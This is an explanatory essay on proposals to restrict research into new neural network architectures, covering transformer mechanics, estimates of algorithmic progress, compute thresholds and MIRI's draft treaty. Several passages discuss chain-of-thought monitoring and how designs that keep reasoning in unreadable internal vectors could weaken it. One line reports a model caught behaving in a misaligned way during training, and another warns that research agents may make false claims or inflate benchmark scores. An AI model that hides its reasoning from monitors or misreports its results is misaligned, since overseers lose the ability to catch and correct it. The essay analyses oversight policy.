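# Restricting Research on New Neural Network Architectures

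## What a neural network architecture is and where a restriction could apply

A neural network's architecture is the set of computations the network performs, their order, and how information passes between them. Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use variants of the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017. Companies and universities keep looking for better designs and publish many of their results.

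Some AI safety researchers and policy groups want to limit that search. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes legally prohibiting research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, makes the far milder remark that "we may want to avoid recurrent architectures", which can carry out long reasoning without producing text.

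### Architecture, weights, data, method and scale

An architecture is a set of formulas with blanks for numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and training determines their values. The developer starts with random weights, runs text through the network, measures the error in its prediction of each next piece of text, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The architecture itself contains no knowledge. The finished model's abilities depend on the trained weights, so two models with identical architectures can differ in everything a user would notice.

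The training data is the text used to train the model. The training method is the procedure for adjusting the weights, and it now usually includes a later stage where the developer rewards correct answers. Scale means the number of weights and the amount of data. Together they largely determine the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for every token of data, where a token is a word or a piece of one. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion weights on ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

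Progress comes from all of these, and architecture accounts for the smaller part. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in the first stage of training two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Eight are changes to architecture. The rest concern the data, the training procedure, more efficient ways of doing the arithmetic, methods for spreading a training run over many chips, and rules for choosing how large a model to train.

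### One pass through a transformer

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard transformer as a token embedding, a position encoding, a stack of layers and an output layer. The embedding is a lookup table that holds one vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in the vocabulary. The position encoding adds a second vector to the first to mark the token's position in the text. After these two steps, a sentence of ten tokens is a row of ten vectors.

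Each layer changes this row in two moves. Attention comes first, and it carries information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the vector with a table of weights. It compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, mixes the values in those proportions, and adds the result (after one more multiplication by weights) to the vector it started from. In "Maria gave Tom the keys because he", the vector for "he" can pick up information from "Tom" this way. Then a feed-forward network works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one table of weights, sets negative numbers to zero, multiplies by a second table, and again adds the result. With *h* for the row of vectors, a layer computes

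*h′* = *h* + attention(*h*)
*h″* = *h′* + feedforward(*h′*)

and passes *h″* up to the next layer, which has the same form and its own weights. The number of layers is the model's depth. The blog Astral Codex Ten put it at around 100 for modern frontier models in September 2026.

At the top of the stack, the output layer turns the last vector in the row into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the stack again on the longer text. The architecture is the set of formulas and their order, while the weights are the numbers in the tables.

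### Why the model has to write things down

Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If each step of a calculation depends on the result of the previous step, the number of layers limits how many steps fit into a pass. Wider layers do more work in parallel but do not raise that limit.

A transformer can get around the limit of its fixed depth by writing out intermediate results, which together form a chain of thought. When the model outputs a result as a token, that token enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass and goes through all the layers. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth can, with *T* such tokens, compute anything that a circuit of *T* simple logic gates can compute. In their construction, each token records the output of one gate, and attention fetches the earlier outputs that the next gate needs. *The Expressive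 Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input's length makes the transformer more powerful on sequential problems.

Li and colleagues also tested the idea on small transformers that they trained from scratch. One task was to work out the combined effect of a series of reshufflings of five objects. Models that wrote out the arrangement after each reshuffling could learn it. Models that had to answer directly mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. To check whether the written steps helped only by supplying more information during training, they gave some of the direct-answer models the same intermediate results as extra training targets, but this did not close the gap. These are toy problems, and the proof that transformers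 cannot solve such tasks without written steps depends on conjectures in complexity theory that are widely believed but unproven. It is harder to determine how much of a commercial model's reasoning has to go through text.

People can read a language model's reasoning at all because of how information moves through a transformer. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the chain of thought is the only way to pass information from later layers back to earlier ones, so long enough step-by-step reasoning has to appear at least partly in the text.

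### Two separate reasons for restriction

The older worry is that efficiency gains could undermine limits on training compute. Compute is convenient to regulate because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Several proposals therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule requires monitoring or forbids training. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal for international control of advanced AI, recommends compute as the measure partly because it is "agnostic to AI architecture", but warns that a threshold may become unviable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper to build.

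How fast that happens is disputed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A dangerous model that would need 10²⁵ FLOP today would fit under that threshold after about two years at the low estimate, or about seven months at the high one. Regulators can lower the threshold in response, but then they have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary consumer computers. Architecture contributes only part of the decline in required compute, but it can contribute a lot at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about sevenfold for the transformer alone.

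The other worry is that a new architecture could make oversight harder. Developers read chains of thought, or have other models read them, to catch a system planning something it should not do. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that this helped it catch misaligned behaviour in a model during training, but adds that the text is not a complete record of what happens inside the model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) calls the method imperfect and possibly fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The choice of architecture is one of those decisions, because if a design sends internal vectors back through layers they have already passed, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly does to a limited extent, more of the reasoning can stay in numbers that nobody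 can yet read reliably.

A design can undermine compute thresholds without making a model's reasoning less readable, though people often conflate the two worries. Astra makes them easy to confuse because, as Fortune (2026) reports, its design both lowers the computing power needed for each prompt and leaves part of the reasoning out of the text. But that computing power is used to run the model, and a threshold on training does not count it. Mixture-of-experts models show how the two worries can differ. They send each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward networks, so they need less computation than ordinary models with the same number of weights. That makes them a problem for compute thresholds, yet Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that they probably have *less* room for unwritten step-by-step computation than ordinary models. Someone drafting a rule might therefore want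 to ban them to protect thresholds, but would have no reason to ban them to protect readable reasoning.

### Where a rule could act

Before a new architecture reaches users, somebody funds the work, researchers test the idea on small models and either publish it or keep it private, and a company trains and deploys a large model that uses it. A restriction could apply at any of these stages.

Funding is the simplest place to apply a restriction. A government can decline to pay for a line of research without forbidding anything. But it can't withhold private money, which funds most of this work. Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, including seven of the eight architectural ones. Their true share may be somewhat lower, since the catalogue starts from two companies' models and developers tend to cite their own colleagues.

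A rule could instead cover researchers, through registration, regular interviews or limits on what they may be hired to do. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But researchers can move, and Barnett's *The Closing Window* identifies states that refuse to cooperate as the obvious destination. Barnett also notes that such rules would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research.

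Small experiments are hard to detect by counting operations. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight graphics processors. That is 1/250 of 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI draft. Barnett calculates that about half of the 36 innovations on his list could still have been developed under a cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half under a limit of eight H100s, a widely used AI chip. These figures leave out failed experiments, so the actual compute used was higher, but researchers under a cap would also learn to use less. Recent architecture work takes much more compute than early work did. The two newest architectural innovations on the list, both from DeepSeek in 2024, took more than 10²³ FLOP each. A cap would restrict such research more,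 but it would not affect designs that are already public.

Large training runs are much easier to detect, so most proposals start with them. But a limit on their size does not stop researchers from finding a better design on a small machine, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that algorithmic improvements can raise a model's performance without its training exceeding the threshold. A size limit also does not protect readable reasoning, because an opaque design below the threshold is as legal as a transparent one. To protect it, inspectors would have to check the method as well as the amount of compute, as Scher and colleagues propose for medium-sized runs.

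A government could order that a paper not be published (prior restraint), or laboratories and journals could choose to hold papers back. Either would slow the spread of a design to other groups, but the group that invented it could keep using it. The public learned of Astra's looped layers, as Hashim recounts, from an anonymous source quoted by the news site *The Information*, after OpenAI had built the model. Papers already in circulation would remain available, and a second group might find the same idea independently.

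The last stage where a restriction could apply is deployment, where the public is most directly exposed. A regulator could refuse to let a company sell or release a model with a forbidden design. The company would still have the model and could use it internally, for instance to speed up its own research. If the weights leaked or the company released them, the rule could do little to control how the model was used. Barnett observes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 processors can run on only a few, and that nobody has a way to prove that every copy of a model's weights is gone.

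### Named designs or all algorithmic progress

At each of these points, the rule must also define what it restricts. It can cover only specific designs or properties of designs, or it can cover algorithmic progress as a whole, which means any improvement in methods, including architecture, that gives the same capability for less training compute.

Whether to restrict specific architectures or algorithmic research in general depends on the motive. A list of forbidden architectures would do little to keep compute thresholds working, because it would omit 28 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue. The MIRI draft therefore covers research on AI algorithms in general, which means it needs exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. Monitoring algorithmic research on that scale would be new. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* describes such monitoring as "not currently widespread practice" and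 attributes this to political and practical difficulties.

A narrower rule is conceivable if the aim is to keep a model's reasoning readable, because the concern is with particular paths that information can take through a network. But it would not address every cause of unreadable reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that training a model to get hard problems right gives its chain of thought a purpose other than resembling human writing, and that much more of this training could make the text harder to interpret even if the architecture stayed the same. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI's researchers link the loss of transparency in recent models to training methods and cost-cutting as well as to architecture.

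The restricted design is also hard to define. The machine-learning researcher Raschka argues that passing data through the same layers again has much the same effect on visible reasoning as building a larger model, which no one proposes to treat as a forbidden architecture. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two possible rules. One would forbid any loop that carries information back without putting it into words. The other would limit the number of computation steps between one readable token and the next, and a very deep ordinary transformer might also exceed that limit.

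## The transformer: how much one new architecture can change

Researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017. Most earlier language models were recurrent networks, typically LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. The transformer replaced that summary with attention. No other architectural change in recent decades has mattered as much to language models, so the transformer is the best available guide to what a ban on new architectures might prevent.

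### Progress measured in saved compute

Researchers express the value of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new architecture reaches a given score with half the training compute the old one needed, its gain is 2.

The usual starting point is the work of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored by how well each predicts the next token in Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of English text. They began with a known formula for a model's prediction error:

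*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the error that no model can remove. They then scale up *N* and *D* according to the model's year, so that a billion weights count for more in a 2020 model than in a 2015 model. They take the rate of growth that best fits the data as the rate of algorithmic progress. They estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 3 each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months.

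To isolate the transformer's effect, they added a term that lowers the removable part of the error for the 103 transformers in the data but not for the 127 other models. The transformer reduced that part by only 4.6%. But error falls so slowly as compute rises that matching this reduction without the transformer would take 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of all the algorithmic gains over nine years, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

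### A gain that grows with scale

The figure of 7.2 comes from a model in which the transformer's advantage hardly changes with the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether this holds by training small LSTMs and small transformers, none with more than 29 million weights, and comparing the compute each needed to reach the same error. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The gap widens as compute increases, so the size of the transformer's advantage depends on how much compute the developer has.

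Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves and estimated a gain of about 77 times at 2017 training budgets. For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to an early form of transformer. They also removed four improvements made after 2017 from a modern transformer, including newer position encodings and activation functions. The older version was less efficient by a roughly constant factor at every size they tested, so the later improvements had made the transformer more efficient without changing how well it scales.

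Together they can account for a gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of that gain comes from the move to the transformer. Most of the rest comes from Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data.

The figure of 352 is questionable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from a research institute that tracks AI trends, points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP. That criticism applied to an earlier version, which extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, but the revised figure still extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Few people have studied how best to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a lower estimate of the transformer's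 advantage at large scale, 10 to 50 times. The evidence that this advantage grows with compute is much stronger than the evidence for its size at any particular amount of compute.

If a new architecture's advantage grows with training compute, a cap on that compute also limits the gain from the architecture. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all algorithmic progress over a decade could amount to only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better chips.

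### Estimates from newer models

Both studies stop at 2023, before companies began to sell models trained to reason at length. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cover the later period. Benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so they placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, on the assumption that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability *C* to training compute *F*:

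*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

The slope *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* stands for the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

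Almost everything here depends on *k*. The Llama 2 models alone would give a factor of 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone would give 20, which the researchers distrust. The range across the three generations is 1 to 50. When the researchers followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead measures how quickly other developers match an existing capability with less compute. For each of a dozen scores on a widely used index of benchmarks, the analysis finds the models that set a new low for the training compute used to reach that score, and draws a line through them. On the median line, the compute required falls by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average gives a factor of 57, which the title rounds up to 60. The individual lines range from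 about 2 to about 30,000 a year, and several rest on only two models. Overall, the author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

In the comments on the full LessWrong version, a reader argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, two models whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author removed both and got an average of 44 and a median of 16, and the reader withdrew the point. Other objections remain, including that newer models may be tuned to the benchmarks and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to use, where this measure does not count it. Still, the same reader thought a factor of 3 was too low for catch-up, and predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

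These estimates disagree partly because they count different things. The 2024 estimate of 3 covers only the first stage of training, judged by next-token prediction. Benchmark scores also reflect some of the later stages, where companies teach models to follow instructions and reason. Catch-up includes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. According to Epoch AI, an early distilled model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The small model's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so distillation looks like a huge efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models in 2025 for this reason.

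Epoch AI's best guess, counting all stages of training, is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This estimate is rough, and its author says it could change with "what I had for breakfast that morning". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written to inform governments, gives a lower range of 2 to 6.

Catch-up is the most relevant measure for a compute cap, because a cap fails once somebody can reach a known dangerous capability with a smaller training run. But the historical rate of catch-up relied on a steady supply of larger models to learn from. A cap would cut off new ones, though smaller models could still learn from existing large models. Catch-up under a cap would therefore probably be slower than 16 to 60 times a year, but none of these studies measures how much slower.

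### How long a cap would hold

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today and the law forbids training above 10²⁴, as the MIRI draft treaty would. The required compute has to fall tenfold before someone can build the system legally. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes

*t* = ln 10 / ln *r* years.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Time until the capability fits under the cap |
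|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1 | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Next-token prediction, 2012–2023 | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark scores of the most capable models | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 10 | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 10 months |
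| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60 | 7 months |

A single new architecture with as large a gain as the 2024 estimate gives for the transformer, a factor of 7.2, would immediately cut the requirement from 10²⁵ to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is still just above the cap, but ordinary progress would close the gap in under four months at a factor of 3 a year, or in about two months at a factor of 6, even if the regulator had expected to have two years before revising the cap.

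The larger estimate of the transformer's gain is more alarming. A 352-fold gain would reduce the training compute needed for the same capability to about 3 × 10²² FLOP, far below the cap. In 2017 nobody had a training budget large enough to achieve a gain of that size, so the gain grew gradually as companies spent more. Companies now have such budgets, so a new design that scaled as well could deliver most of its advantage in its first large training run.

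Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an improvement in computation per dollar of about 1.3 times a year. Together with a factor of 3 from better methods, this cuts the cost of training to a fixed capability nearly fourfold each year. A cap set in FLOP doesn't adjust for chip prices, so as chips get cheaper, more people can afford a run just below it.

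### Architecture's share of the gains

None of these yearly rates measures the effect of architecture alone. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their 2024 method cannot distinguish better algorithms from better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of the improvement. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages and now use heavily processed text, some of it written by other models. Epoch AI makes the same argument by comparing OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek's V3, released almost six years later. Progress of 10 times a year would make V3 about a million times more efficient, but the two architectures do not differ enough to explain a gain anywhere near that large.

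Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of changing model recipes and training data. They took representative public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0. The same change in recipes, which include the training procedure as well as the architecture, was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7.

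Their yearly rates allow a rough estimate of what a freeze would have achieved. With both data and model recipes improving, the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell by a factor of 1.57 a year, so a tenfold fall would take 5.1 years. With better data alone, it fell by a factor of 1.51 a year, and a tenfold fall would take 5.6 years. On these figures, stopping every change to model recipes after GPT-2 would have delayed a tenfold fall by about six months.

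That probably understates what architecture contributed. The experiments were tiny, and careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones. Patel and Han also argue that the main value of work on models was to make large training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and a design that prevents this may save no compute at small scale. Other architectural changes help only after training. Multi-query attention, for example, makes a finished model cheaper to run, but Epoch AI puts its training gain at 1, meaning none.

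More importantly, both GPT-2 and the 2025 recipe are transformers, so the comparison covers a period of refinement and omits the jump before it. This is why Patel and Han can find a small role for models while Gundlach and colleagues trace 72% of the gains since 2012 to one architecture. Gundlach and colleagues infer that progress comes in rare jumps separated by long periods of small improvements, and that future gains may depend on a fundamentally new design. If so, a ban on architecture research would slow progress very little in a typical year. Its value would depend on whether it prevented the next jump, and with only one past jump as evidence, it is hard to judge how likely or how large another would be. Millidge does think laboratories are becoming more willing to change their architectures, and cites DeepSeek's redesigned attention and Google's Gemma 3n.

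### What it takes to find a new design

A government might hope to prevent such a jump by limiting the compute available for experiments. Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations gives some idea of how low that limit would have to be. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. The totals for the eight architectural innovations follow.

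| Innovation | Year | Compute used in the paper's experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm (a simpler way to keep internal numbers in range) | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| SwiGLU (a change to the feed-forward network) | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Rotary embedding adjusted for long texts | 2023 | 1.0 × 10²² |
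| DeepSeekMoE (a mixture-of-experts design) | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |

The most consequential design on the list also took the least compute to develop. Five of the eight projects each used less in total than the draft treaty's monitoring level of 10²² FLOP. Each total combines many separate runs, so some of the other three projects may also have had no single run above that level.

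The trend is more favourable to a regulator. Barnett finds that the compute used in experiments has grown about 2.5-fold a year, leaving out innovations that needed almost no training. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 would use 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100 chips, and caps at those levels might slow progress. But researchers used more compute partly because they had it, and under a cap they would use it more sparingly. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would need to combine them with legal restrictions on the research. He also doubts that American export controls on chips do much to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

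Gundlach and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. If the best designs show their full advantage only in large runs, researchers with small budgets may not recognise them, and limits on compute could substantially slow discovery. Barnett's method would miss this effect, since he counts the paper that introduced an idea and often leaves out the later, larger experiments that showed it was worth using. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

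The transformer's history supports Barnett. Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments show that it clearly outperforms the LSTM in models small enough for a student to train, and its inventors found it using eight graphics processors. A compute cap would have hidden its advantage only if it had been worse than the LSTM in small models and overtaken it in larger ones. Designs that follow this pattern may exist, and a cap would help to keep them undiscovered, but a list of successful innovations cannot show how many there are. A cap would more reliably delay the expensive work of confirming that a promising design still performs well in a model large enough to matter.

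### Automated search

Companies and universities are also trying to automate the search for new architectures. Neural architecture search, in which a program generates and tests many designs, predates current language models. Those models now write the code for new designs, run the experiments and use the results to choose what to try next. The better this works, the more any control on research would depend on limiting access to chips rather than on rules for researchers.

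*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim. It reports that its system, ASI-Arch, found 105 "state-of-the-art" architectures in 1,773 experiments on linear attention. The computation these designs need grows in proportion to the length of the text, while in ordinary attention it grows with the square of the length. The best architecture beat DeltaNet, an existing linear attention design, by nearly three times the margin that Mamba2, another efficient design, does.

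*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same kind of search with the same counts, 1,773 rounds and 105 successes, so it probably describes the same run and does not confirm the result independently. It describes the 105 more cautiously, as designs that beat the DeltaNet baseline in a verification phase. The researchers selected five of them for larger tests. The system began with about 150 notes drawn from 100 published papers on efficient designs, so it was extending a line of work people had already begun, which is a much smaller change than replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

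Other work suggests why a larger jump may be difficult. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that language models struggle to produce complex architectures that run correctly, and that they favour a narrow set of patterns from their training data. The Sony researchers therefore use a conventional algorithm to direct the search and a language model to fill in details. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) finds that a language model's proposals improve a design quickly, but that the gains then level off, and a conventional search from that point improves the design further. In control experiments, these gains came mainly from the architecture, with a smaller part from the training settings that the model chose.

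Automated search could also weaken attempts to keep a design secret. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), which applied an agent to models of molecules, reports that the agent converged on effective changes to the transformer without being told to look for them. It also reports that such changes largely carry over between fields at the small scale tested. If these findings hold more widely, withholding a paper would delay other groups less, because their agents could find the same idea.

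It is hard to judge from the developers' own scores how much of this is real progress. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) warns that agents may make false claims, overlook earlier work, or raise a benchmark score without improving the model's broader abilities. The same caution applies to *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), which claims that its agent outperformed human experts at improving a small language model. Its benchmark runs on a single graphics processor, so a regulator trying to stop this kind of search by monitoring compute would have to monitor individual machines.

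## The draft treaty that would ban research on better AI algorithms

Nobody knows whether governments could monitor small computers on a large scale, and many people would object if they tried. The alternative is to stop the research that would make small computers dangerous. MIRI's Technical Governance Team took that approach in the draft agreement it published in November 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote fifteen articles for governments to adopt, with a commentary on each. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. In the July 2026 conference version, they concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

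### The limits on training

The agreement would begin with the United States and China. They would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either could veto a decision. A technical body under the Council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. Other countries could join without automatically gaining a seat on the Council.

The rules for training depend on the size of the run:

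- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must first hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- For models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10²³ FLOP is illegal. Anyone can already download many of these models, so governments cannot recall them, but they could stop people from making large changes to them.

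Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave a margin in case methods keep improving despite the ban. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by their count, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. On fairly optimistic assumptions, even a cluster this small could reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the largest of 2025 and 500 times the ceiling, would take it roughly a thousand years.

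Those times are reassuring only if methods don't improve, which is why the treaty would ban research on better ones. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years, and 16 unmonitored H100s could train it in 81 days. After a little over four years it would need less than 10²² FLOP, and the developer would not have to tell anyone.

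### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII applies to research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing resources needed to develop it. It also covers training spread over many sites that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get round the compute thresholds. The remaining categories are better AI chip designs and better ways to manufacture the chips. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide.

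Article VIII refers to methods for training general-purpose AI systems, which the draft leaves undefined, and does not mention architectures. Elsewhere the draft defines a different phrase, "methods used to create frontier models", and that definition lists architectures first, ahead of data curation, training algorithms and much else. The commentary still makes it clear enough that Article VIII is meant to cover architectures, because it cites the transformer to show how fast a new method can raise capabilities.

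The draft exempts and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. The exemption does not cover work that advances general cognitive capabilities, but researchers cannot always tell in advance whether their work will do so. Google's researchers introduced the transformer mainly as a system for machine translation, and under these rules they could have claimed the exemption in good faith.

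A Research Controls division within the technical body would classify restricted research as either *controlled* or *banned*. Controlled research could continue, but the researcher's government would have to monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Banned research would be illegal, and every government would have to prevent it within its borders. Article VIII gives no criteria for choosing between the two, so a government could sign without knowing whether work on a new attention mechanism would be illegal or monitored.

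Governments would also have to avoid assisting, encouraging or sharing banned research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues made the list of activities long to close gaps between countries. If a company in one country hired a researcher in another to operate chips in a third, each government would be responsible for stopping the part in its own country. The article does not say whether a university could still teach a method that was public before the agreement.

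Each member country sends a representative to the Research Controls division, which answers researchers' questions and can change both the definition of restricted research and the line between controlled and banned work. The United States and China can each veto these changes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can redraw the boundaries alone and immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A research project could therefore become illegal overnight. The speed of change in AI explains why the draft allows this, but such sudden changes would make research near the boundary hard to plan or fund.

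### The broader version on the book's website

An earlier version of the treaty appears on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Article VIII of that version restricts far more research than the November 2025 draft does.

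| Subject | Website version | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI methods | Any improvement in capabilities, or in the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI | Significant gains towards superintelligence, or dramatic cuts in the resources needed to develop such systems |
| Approaches other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance towards superintelligence |
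| Decentralised training | All methods, plus any method optimised for consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities or evade the thresholds |
| Chips | Better manufacturing and better designs | The same |
| Specific applications | No exemption in the article | Permitted if they do not advance general capabilities |

The website version would restrict multi-query attention, which makes models more efficient to run but not to train, because its text covers efficiency in use. The later draft probably would not. Both versions would restrict a design with the transformer's advantages.

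The narrower wording is easier to defend to scientists, but it may miss much of the progress that the ban is meant to stop. Ten changes that each make training 1.26 times as efficient produce a tenfold gain together, though none is dramatic on its own. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover *all* research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable. That is close to the website version and much wider than the treaty article itself, which would allow research on modest improvements.

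### The case for a ban

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they support it because they see no other way to make a compute cap last. If AI methods kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable even if it proves possible.

They also worry about sudden advances like the transformer. Governments could see steady progress weakening the agreement and respond in time, but a sudden advance might come with little warning. A method that greatly improved results from running or fine-tuning existing models would be especially dangerous, because the agreement lets people keep using those models.

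Their remaining argument is about alternatives to deep learning, the training of large neural networks that current AI depends on. If one worked, it would probably need far less compute, and limits on chips would no longer prevent superintelligence.

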